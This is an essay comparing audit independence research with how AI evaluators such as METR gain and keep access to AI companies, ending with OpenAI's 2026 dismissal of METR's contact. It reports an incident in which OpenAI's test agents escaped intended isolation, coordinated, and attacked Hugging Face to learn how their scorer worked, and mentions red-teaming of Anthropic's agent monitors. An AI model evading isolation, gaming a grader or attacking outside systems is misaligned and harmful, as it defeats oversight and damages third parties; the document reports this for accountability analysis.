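In an early version of *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, He, Pittman and colleagues studied 6,998 annual observations of Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2010. A school tie between an auditor and an audit committee member made a modified opinion about 33 per cent less likely, after they allowed for the auditor's ties with managers and other directors. Friendship with the client's managers is an obvious danger, but a tie with the committee could have been useful, because its members are directors who are supposed to oversee the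 auditor and support unwelcome findings against management.

Fewer modified opinions need not mean worse audits, because an auditor with a friend on the committee might persuade the managers to correct the accounts before publication, making a warning unnecessary. To test this, He and colleagues checked what happened to the accounts afterwards. Clients whose auditors had such a friend had more corrections and penalties than other companies, so the auditors had missed or tolerated real errors. The effect was generally concentrated where the tie was likely to matter most, for example where the friend chaired the committee or had studied in the same department as the auditor.

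Auditors and committee members usually go to university long before the audit, so a lenient audit cannot have caused the school tie. A company that wants leniency could still look for an auditor who went to the same university as a committee member. He and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because companies choose an audit firm, which then assigns the individual auditors. The version they published in 2017 also counted ties between former professors and their students, and between people who had once worked for the same employer.

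Wu Donghui, who worked on both studies, concludes in CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* that guanxi between auditors and clients does more harm than good. Even when connected auditors modified an opinion, the modification tended to be milder. School ties did less damage in large audit firms, which have more reputation to lose, and when the auditor came from another region.

Ties of this kind do not always have the same effect. In a 2012 study by Kwon and Yi, cited by He and colleagues, social ties between South Korean auditors and chief executives were associated with better accounts and higher fees. American research on companies that hire their former auditors has mixed results. Some studies found worse audits, but Naiker and Sharma (2009) found fewer weaknesses in financial controls where a former audit partner sat on the audit committee. Such a member brings experience as well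 as friendship, which may explain the better result. The Chinese findings also come from a country where investors rarely sue auditors, so a lenient auditor there risks less.

Chen, Liu and colleagues use a bargaining model to explain how money can strengthen the temptation. Suppose a partner has moved to a new firm and would gain *w* from keeping a client for another year. An audit of quality *q* takes effort *kq*² and leaves the partner with an expected legal liability of *l*(1 − *q*). With nothing else at stake, the partner chooses quality *l*/2*k*, which minimises the sum of effort and expected liability. The client's manager benefits in proportion to any reduction in quality. If the two strike the bargain that maximises the product of their gains, a standard solution in game theory, quality falls by √(*w*/3*k*). The reduction therefore doubles if the client is worth four times as much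 to the partner.

The researchers tested this with confidential data from the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which since 2001 has collected each listed client's profit before and after the audit. The difference is the audit adjustment. Chinese companies tend to overstate their profits, and auditors cut them by ten per cent on average between 2001 and 2005. In cases where both signing auditors later moved to the same firm, the clients that would follow them had smaller downward adjustments before the move than the clients that stayed behind, by 2 per cent of total assets. After the move, the followers' downward adjustments were still smaller than those of the partners' new clients, by 0.9 per cent.

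When only one of the two signing auditors moved, Chen, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference before or after the move. The co-signer who was staying had nothing to gain from pleasing the client and seems to have kept the departing colleague from doing so. The estimate for the period before the move is based on only 16 annual audits in which both auditors later moved, so its exact size is unreliable. But the researchers found the same pattern in discretionary accruals, for which they had a larger sample.

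Leniency can also take time to appear. In the first year after Andersen's collapse, the most aggressive clients that had followed their old team became more cautious, and their accruals were no longer unusual. Chen, Su and Wu found the same restraint in China in the first year after a forced change. Over the next two years, however, the accounts of aggressive clients that still had their former partner became significantly more aggressive. Those of aggressive clients that had followed to the new firm but had a different partner there did not. Judged on the first report alone, the tie would have seemed harmless. The partners may have been careful while regulators were paying attention and relaxed afterwards.

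Obligation was predicted to affect only how prominently an evaluator reports a failure. The milder wording of the opinions fits that prediction, but the later corrections indicate that auditors also let wrong figures through, which is somewhat worse.

### Rules that replace the partner or the firm

Close ties between an audit partner and a client can impair the audit, so many countries limit how long a partner may serve the same client. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, bars the lead partner and the reviewing partner from working on the same listed company's audit for more than five years in a row. Both must then stay off that audit for five years, but their firm can keep the client indefinitely.

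The European Union limits how long both partners and firms can audit the same client. Under rules adopted in 2014, the main partners on the audit of a listed company, bank or insurer must step down after at most seven years and wait three years before they return. The firm must normally leave after ten years and wait four. Member states may extend the firm's term to twenty years if the company invites competing bids, or to twenty-four if it hires two firms to do the audit jointly.

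When the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced its own partner rotation rule in 2003, it gave as a reason that some clients follow their auditors to new firms. It said some companies announced a new auditor when "only the audit firm changed, but the signing auditor remained". A rule that replaced only the firm would not end the tie between the client and the signing auditor.

Partner rotation is compulsory succession. The new partner takes over the post, the files and usually some of the junior staff, and the client has to accept whoever arrives. Firm rotation breaks all of these connections at once, unless the old team moves to the new firm.

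Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments to test whether partner rotation improves audits. They found more frequent adjustments in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. One would expect a new partner to notice things the previous one missed. The increase in the last year suggests that partners also take more care when they know a colleague will soon review their work.

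A new partner's disagreement with the old one's adjustments could explain why adjustments increase after rotation, but not why the departing partner also made more of them. In an article by ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, Professor Zhang says that a long relationship between auditor and client may undermine audit quality, and that regulators can interrupt it by requiring rotation. According to ACCA, the research suggests that changing the partner can improve an audit without a change of firm. But the evidence is about the years around the handover, so it does not show that audits remain better in the middle of the new partner's term.

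The main drawback of rotation is that the client loses an auditor who knows its business. The new auditor must learn how the client makes its money, how its computer systems record a sale and which estimates have gone wrong before. Blouin and colleagues cite a 2003 report by the US General Accounting Office, which estimated that mandatory rotation of firms would add at least 17 per cent to the cost of the first year's audit. That figure includes 11 per cent for helping the new auditor understand the company and 6 per cent for selecting the auditor. The large audit firms told the office that in their first years with a client, access to the previous team and its papers would help them more than extra checks of their own.

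The effect on quality is less certain than the effect on cost. Blouin and colleagues cite a study by Deis and Giroux of small firms that audited American school districts, which found that quality declined as the relationship grew longer. They also cite a much larger study by Myers and others, which used more than 41,000 annual observations of listed companies and found that longer relationships went with better accounts. Companies tend to keep auditors they get on with, so neither study shows what would happen if the law ended a relationship that both sides wanted to continue.

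Andersen's closure did end such relationships. Among its clients with the most aggressive accounts, those that chose an entirely new auditor still had unusually high accruals a year later, whereas those that kept their team did not. Blouin and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that mandatory rotation improves financial reporting. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the clients chose whether to keep their team and the Chinese results suggest that one year is too short to judge. Other researchers found that the accounts of former Andersen clients as a whole became more cautious, which may reflect sceptical new auditors or the fear of being sued after Enron.

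The results for partners and firms are compatible if most of the useful knowledge stays in the firm's files and with the colleagues who remain. A new partner can then question old judgements and still ask those colleagues why the client values its stock in an odd way, while a new firm has no such colleagues to ask. Bank supervisors, who rotate their examiners, face the same choice between familiarity and independence.

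### What carries over to AI evaluation

Nearly all of this research is about auditors who leave, so it applies most directly to Daniel. If he moved to a rival evaluator, Ruth's company might well want to take its next evaluation to him, and the auditing results suggest that it would be keenest to do so if he had been lenient. A company that changes evaluators to follow a reviewer therefore deserves a closer look. Ruth is the contact at the company, so her departure is more like that of a finance director who got on with the auditor and is replaced by someone new. The study by Seabright and colleagues comes nearest to that case.

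Evaluators could easily adopt the second signature used in the Chinese audits, where leniency disappeared when one of the two signers had no stake in the client's goodwill. An evaluator could ask a colleague who has never dealt with Ruth to read the same evidence and sign the same report. Ruth and Daniel could remain friends, so he could still receive the log she sent without being asked. Evaluators could also disclose shared universities and former employers along with their donors. Wu recommends giving users of financial reports this information about auditors, and disclosure would do much less harm than a ban on friendly contact.

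Rotation is harder to copy for AI evaluators because most places don't legally require AI companies to have outside evaluations. A listed company must have an audit, so if it loses its auditor, it has to find another and give it access. All 407 companies in the Andersen study had chosen a new auditor by August 2002, within six months of the firm's indictment. If a rule made Daniel step down after five years, Ruth's company could treat his successor as a stranger and send only what the contract lists, or decline the next evaluation altogether. A rotation rule for evaluators would work much better if companies also had to give the replacement access.

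Companies that want a new auditor also have plenty of choice. *EY, KPMG, and Chinese Auditors Take On Former PwC Clients in China* (Zhou, 2024) reported that, of the first 34 Chinese companies to leave PwC in 2024 over its audits of the property developer Evergrande, 28 had found a replacement by mid-June. Bloomberg Tax's *China Sees Record Auditor Changes by A-Share Firms* (2025) reported that by the following April more than 1,100 listed Chinese companies had changed auditors for their 2024 accounts, and that six audit firms, including PwC, had lost 603 clients between them. By contrast, few organisations can test a frontier model with its safeguards off and keep the results secret. If each had to leave after a fixed term, an AI company would soon return to one it had used before. Rotating the lead reviewer within an evaluator is more practical, and the Chinese findings on partners suggest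 that it could provide much of the benefit. Even this may be difficult for a small nonprofit where only one or two people understand a particular company's systems.

Another difference is that an audit partner's income depends on keeping clients, while METR takes no payment from AI companies. This removes the fee from the bargain that Chen, Liu and colleagues describe, but it doesn't reduce *w* to zero. Early access to an unreleased model is very valuable to an evaluator whose research and reputation depend on it, and a friendly company can offer it again.

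Auditing also has settled standards, which let researchers detect leniency. A modified opinion has a fixed meaning, so researchers can count how often connected auditors issue one, and later corrections to the accounts show what an auditor missed. AI evaluators' reports have no standard verdict, and a reassuring report may have been wrong even if the model causes no disaster. Researchers therefore could not currently repeat the Chinese studies on AI evaluators.

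Evaluators could start collecting the data such a study would need. The Chinese accountants' institute records a company's profit before and after the audit, and according to ACCA, Professor Zhang thinks such records make it easier for regulators to review auditors' work. An evaluator could similarly keep both the company's first draft of a safety claim and the version it finally accepted, with the names of the people on both sides. After some years, a researcher could compare how much the claims changed when those people knew each other well, when they were strangers, and when one of them had just been replaced.

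## METR's access to AI companies and the people it depended on

At the start of 2024, METR had no formal arrangement with any AI company. In May 2026 it published an assessment of four of them, based partly on non-public models and information. All four took part voluntarily, so METR's access depended on people inside the companies.

### From informal pilots to the Frontier Risk Report

METR separated from the Alignment Research Center in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work. Its staff thought at the time that companies' reluctance to share access and information limited METR's work more than a lack of capacity or expertise did. Some of what they wanted, such as placing one employee inside a company to observe how it operated, would have taken METR little work.

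METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 went further than the early pilots. METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and the tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But the answers came from OpenAI, so their reliability depended on the honesty and knowledge of the people who wrote them.

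OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication. Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, later said that METR had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI had received on 1 August. Sato said that the redactions did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and thought this kind of review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight.

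In October 2025, METR reviewed a document in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. For many claims, however, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It warned that its own practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

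Each of these projects dealt with particular models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for November set out a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The first such report was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers), and told METR how they used the models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one part of the study, in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tried to fool the software that monitors its AI agents.

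METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, but it had no editorial control over the conclusions. A company could also leave the project without a public announcement.

Approval rights give a company more power than redaction rights. A company with redaction rights must ask for a passage to be removed, whereas evidence that needs approval stays out until the company agrees. A contact who is too busy or cautious to reply can therefore keep it private without objecting. The option to leave silently made it easier for a hesitant company to join, but leaving would then do little harm to its public reputation. METR had to keep all four companies willing to take part until the end, and it has acknowledged that this kind of work relies on strong working relationships.

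METR then gained more access. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. It next investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team.

Friendship does not explain all of METR's access to AI companies. Four competitors took part in the Frontier Risk Report, and a friendly manager at one of them could not have brought in the other three. METR had also published work that a new manager could read without knowing anyone there. The companies may also have wanted an outside opinion as legislators and the public grew more worried about AI. Still, people at METR and the companies knew each other unusually well.

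### Careers and friendships across the field

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. A shared office is a guanxi base, as it was for Ruth and Daniel when they were students. Someone from METR and someone from a company it evaluates can meet at lunch without arranging it.

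Former workplaces connect people as well. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI in 2019, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Chris Painter, METR's president in 2026, did part-time contract work with her there. Barnes later worked at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. In 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

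Barnes has said that an agreement she signed with OpenAI probably had some effect on what she said after leaving. It contained a non-disparagement clause, which restricts criticism of a former employer. The possible financial penalties did not influence her, but she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, "so that e.g. labs can trust me with confidential information". She assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. She also thought that many researchers, including herself, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies with more than a few trusted people.

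Her account is good evidence that personal trust matters in this field, since she expected companies to judge her by how she had treated an earlier one. It also shows a downside for the public, who are not among the few people companies trust. Companies show more to an evaluator known for discretion, but the evaluator may have to limit what they tell the public to keep that reputation.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some in the White House and at AI companies considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. That answers the question about the board seat, but readers might also want to know that he used to work at OpenAI.

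AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies were well suited to evaluating models. Both claims are probably true, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned it at one of the companies. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at an AI company would leave METR with hardly anyone to do the work, so the practical question is which ties should keep a person off a particular review.

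### Gyges's criticism and METR's rules

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give embedded evaluators such as METR continuing access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay's five main objections concern friendships, staff numbers, free use of models, donors and METR's lack of power.

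Gyges considers the friendships the most serious problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, as would one whose boss had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic altogether by that standard. He praises METR's candour about its social ties but doubts that candour is enough.

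METR's conflict-of-interest policy takes such ties into account. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), under the policy METR should record the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is better than a list of forbidden investments because it can also identify a close friendship as a conflict. But METR applies the test to itself, and people who have spent years in a close-knit field may not notice what would trouble an outsider. For example, a shared office may seem too ordinary to mention.

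METR's confidentiality rules reduce a different danger, that a friend will hear something confidential. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation know the details of an unreleased model or which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversations where everyone knows the developer. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them that they can reveal a secret through a meeting title on a room-booking screen, or by confirming that METR does *not* have access to something.

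These rules give a company grounds for institutional trust in METR. They also make Gyges's objection less serious, since a company has less reason to fear gossip at Constellation. But they don't show readers that a reviewer was willing to be harsh. One rule even makes this slightly harder to show, because staff are not supposed to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Such a rule is hard to avoid, but it means that almost all criticism based on inside knowledge has to appear in METR's official reports.

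The strict separation also creates a problem when someone leaves. If only two or three METR researchers know which company they are dealing with, only they can get to know its staff through the work. To pool these ties, as the bearing company could have done with Lin's, METR would have to tell more people which company is involved.

Gyges points out that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and thinks that only a fraction of the 35 work directly on model evaluations. METR lists at least 25 technical staff, although many of them do research that involves no particular company. METR's policies cannot make up for a small staff, and the confidentiality rules make the problem a little worse by limiting how many people can help with any one review. METR does have money to hire, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August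 2026. A small team can also do useful work by checking a sample, as a financial auditor does with transactions. But the team has to know what it is sampling from, and METR has said that it relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims.

Gyges also objects that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and sell the use of their models. Tokens worth millions of dollars are a substantial benefit, even if METR would never resell them, as Gyges is sure it wouldn't. METR says it uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens spent on testing the donor's model hardly count as a gift, since the tests could not happen without them. Tokens spent on METR's other research are harder to defend, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. In the bargaining model from auditing, they would be part of *w*, what an evaluator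 stands to gain by keeping a company friendly. METR could reduce this benefit by paying for the tokens it uses in general research, or at least publish what they would have cost.

The objection about donors is less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges says its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. METR has since mostly cut that tie, in Gyges's account, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a US research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects everyone involved expected METR to receive the money, but admits this is impossible to prove.

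METR's ban on gifts from frontier companies' employees extends to gifts made at their direction, but not to gifts from investors or from foundations that pass on investors' money. However, METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. If the $71 million includes the RAND grant, the grant is about a seventh of the total. Losing that much would hurt METR, but it could carry on. The indirect connection to Anthropic therefore seems a weaker reason for doubt than the friendships, which affect the people who write the reports.

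Last, Anthropic could take away any power METR has. Gyges ranks this objection lowest, but it may be the strongest, since no METR policy can stop a company from ending its access. METR could respond only by showing that it will criticise a company that might shut it out. In March 2026, METR published several new vulnerabilities that its researcher had found in Anthropic's monitoring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with the danger of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic nevertheless let METR evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September and gave it more access in October.

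Anthropic had good reason to dislike both publications, and METR did not hide them. This is evidence against the prediction that mutual obligation makes unwelcome findings harder to report. The evidence is limited because METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. An evaluator that told a company not to release a model would strain the relationship much more.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would be a cheap way to answer the objection about friendships, since METR would no longer be judging its own friendships. The accountants could identify who should have recused themselves, though not whether a technical conclusion was right.

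### How Apollo Research and Transluce compare

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks a healthy evaluation industry should resemble older ones in which professionals charge for their work. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. No one with a financial interest in an organisation may take part in evaluating it.

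Apollo's recusal rule is clearer than METR's test and leaves less to judgement, because it depends only on whether a person owns shares. But Apollo's published rules cover money and the honest presentation of results, not friends, spouses or former colleagues, so an Apollo researcher in Daniel's position could go climbing with Ruth without breaking them. Like an audit firm, Apollo also has more to lose financially if a company stops using it, whereas METR would lose only access and tokens. METR's policy is stricter about a company's money and takes more account of personal ties.

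The nearest comparison for Transluce is AEF-1, a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation is employed by the company under review or one of its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question does not cover recently ended jobs, past consulting work or offers of future employment. One co-author of a Transluce report had previously consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion. The report examined how models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, respond to users' mental health problems. A truthful answer to the question about current employment would not have revealed the consulting work.

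Bak-Coleman found similar gaps at METR. An economist who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent employment. In METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, although it could correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. The disclosure counts in METR's favour, but it does not remove the incentive to please a prospective employer. Scientific journals often ask about several past years; the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks about the previous 48 months. Evaluators could easily adopt a similar period, and could keep anyone who is discussing a job with a company off reviews of that company.

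A longer period of disclosure would also help show whether trust follows people when they change employers. If the economist's former colleagues at OpenAI answer his questions more fully than a stranger's, METR benefits from a tie he formed while working there. Nobody has published data on whether this happens. Researchers could find out by comparing a list of past employers with a record of what each company agreed to share.

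### When the contacts leave

Safety staff at AI companies change jobs often. In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic the same month. That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that about 30 people at the company had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and that only about 16 remained. If his estimate was right, nearly half had left within months. He thought they had given up one by one rather than coordinated their departures.

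In September 2026, Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at once, including its contact for METR. METR's leadership has also changed. Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes became head of research in April 2024, and by September 2026 Painter was testifying to the US Senate as METR's president. A company that got to know one METR leader in 2023 might have dealt with two more since.

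A simple calculation illustrates why an evaluator could gain from having several contacts. Suppose that METR and a company deal with each other through one person on each side, and that each person has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The probability that both are still there after one year is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After two years it is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, so even with this fairly modest turnover, at least one of the two is more likely than not to have left.

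Each pair has a 0.59 probability of breaking up within two years. If three pairs have no one in common, and everyone leaves or stays independently of everyone else, the probability that all three break up is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.21, so the probability that at least one stays intact is 0.79. With five pairs, it rises to 0.93. Under these assumptions, an evaluator could apparently make itself almost safe from departures by introducing more of its staff to more of the company's.

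These figures are reassuring because they assume that contacts leave independently of one another. But contacts at one company often work in the same team, report to the same manager and read the same announcement about a change of strategy. A dismissal or reorganisation can remove several of them in a day. Kokotajlo's account suggests that even people who decide separately may leave for the same reason.

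To allow for this, suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that removes all of the company's contacts together. In a year without such an event, each contact leaves with a probability of one in nine, so each contact's total annual risk of leaving stays at 20 per cent. METR's staff still leave independently. A single pair is as likely to survive two years as before, but extra pairs help less. They would help even less if every departure from the company came from shared events.

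| How the company's contacts leave | One pair intact after two years | At least one of three pairs intact | Upper limit with any number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.41 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Half of each person's risk comes from shared events | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| All of it comes from shared events | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The upper limit is the probability that no shared event happens in two years. If the chance of one is 10 per cent each year, the limit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Knowing more people at the company doesn't raise it, because a shared event removes every contact on one side and leaves no pair. If METR's contacts also all left together for reasons of their own, three pairs would be no safer than one, and the probability would fall back to 0.41.

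So where the contacts work matters as well as how many there are. Three safety researchers on one team are likely to have many of the same reasons to leave. A safety researcher, a security engineer and a lawyer probably have fewer in common, though the lawyer may not know which logs to ask for.

The arithmetic also counts every departure as a complete loss, which overstates the loss when people leave one at a time and someone can still introduce METR to the successor. After a mass departure, nobody is left to make the introduction, and dismissed staff may lose access to their email before they can write to METR.

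## OpenAI's dismissal of its contact for METR in October 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak became METR's technical contact. Five weeks after the investigators published their report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him.

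### The investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they explain that they first planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they raised questions about how the company had built its datasets, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They then pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

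OpenAI set the limits of the work. It chose the dates, agreed on seven questions, and excluded its own internal investigation and earlier incidents during training. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the terms they worked under. They stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

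Both sides published on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the independent analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's account was 37. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

The two return visits are the kind of help that a contract can't easily specify. Someone at OpenAI had to take METR's complaints seriously and assemble better data while the company was still dealing with the incident. Korbak may have argued for this, but no public evidence shows which employees did. METR also had formal dealings with OpenAI before he took on this role, so his departure did not remove its only connection to the company. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team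 had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

### Two accounts of the dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Tech Times UK relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

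Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the only reason he heard was "the way I communicated with METR". He said nobody gave him details or anything in writing.

The other two described different reasons. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and had reported the mistake to the executive within minutes.

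On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied that they had gone beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest models. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access. They asked it to keep its promises to evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

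OpenAI replied publicly the next day that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". In a statement to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

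OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold details, since a precise description of a leaked secret can leak it again. Privacy may also limit what an employer says about former staff. However, OpenAI's public statements don't identify a document, a date or a rule, so outsiders cannot compare them with the researchers' replies. The statements also leave METR's part unclear. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, but the statement to NPR suggests that work with an evaluator was at least part of the complaint.

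The researchers' account is more specific, but they have an obvious interest in it. Both sides may also be partly right. OpenAI may have had a real breach in mind, and its managers may have explained it so badly that Korbak left believing he had been dismissed for doing his job.

### Earlier ties to evaluators

According to the letter, Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Balesni had helped found Apollo Research in 2023, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, so Balesni and Wang had both worked for outside evaluators. The letter mentions no earlier job or project connecting Korbak with METR.

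It does mention a position paper that the three started before they joined OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses how far people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. The paper lists Korbak's affiliation as the UK AI Security Institute, and its roughly forty authors include METR founder Beth Barnes and Greenblatt, who later investigated the Hugging Face incident.

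This is an earlier tie but a weak one, because two people on such a long author list may hardly know each other. It also doesn't show that anyone chose Korbak for his connections. The investigators' main task was to read the agents' reasoning, which was his specialty. If he and METR's staff did come to trust each other personally, they may have done so during the investigation, as most of the Chinese managers did with people they met through work.

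### The four predictions

If trust between a company and an evaluator works like guanxi, candid information should decrease when the contact leaves. OpenAI's removal of METR's contact is well documented, but whether METR learned less afterwards can only be inferred, because there is no public record of what OpenAI's staff told METR informally before and after October. Korbak's largest known task for METR had also ended in August, so less communication in the autumn could simply mean that the investigation was over.

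The three researchers wrote that, beyond the loss of one contact, the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work with outsiders as they had before. Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment stops people from doing what they are allowed to do. Guanxi alone would not predict this effect, because the departure of Lin, the bearing salesman, gave his colleagues no reason to be less frank with their own customers.

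The fear is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak dismissed can be sure of avoiding a similar one only by having fewer conversations. But the evidence comes from three people who had already left and were in dispute with the company. METR could test the claim by counting how many OpenAI employees approach it unprompted each month, though OpenAI has since formally restricted some of these conversations, so a drop could result from the rules as well as from fear.

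The second prediction, that a successor starts with almost no trust without an introduction, fits the way Korbak left. He had little chance to introduce anyone, and Balesni, who might have vouched for METR instead, left at the same time. Extra contacts are less useful than they seem when one event can remove several of them. But METR already had a record that a new contact could read, and it had dealt with OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff. Only METR and OpenAI can know whether the next contact has been as forthcoming as Korbak.

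Two months is too short to tell whether METR's trust in Korbak will follow him to another employer. The dismissal might improve METR's opinion of him, since he lost his job after dealing with METR, but it might also make another company's security staff hesitate to let him speak to evaluators at all.

On 16 November, about six weeks after OpenAI dismissed Balesni, his former employer Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this as a continuation of earlier joint research, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming. Apollo's relationship with OpenAI evidently did not depend on Balesni staying there.

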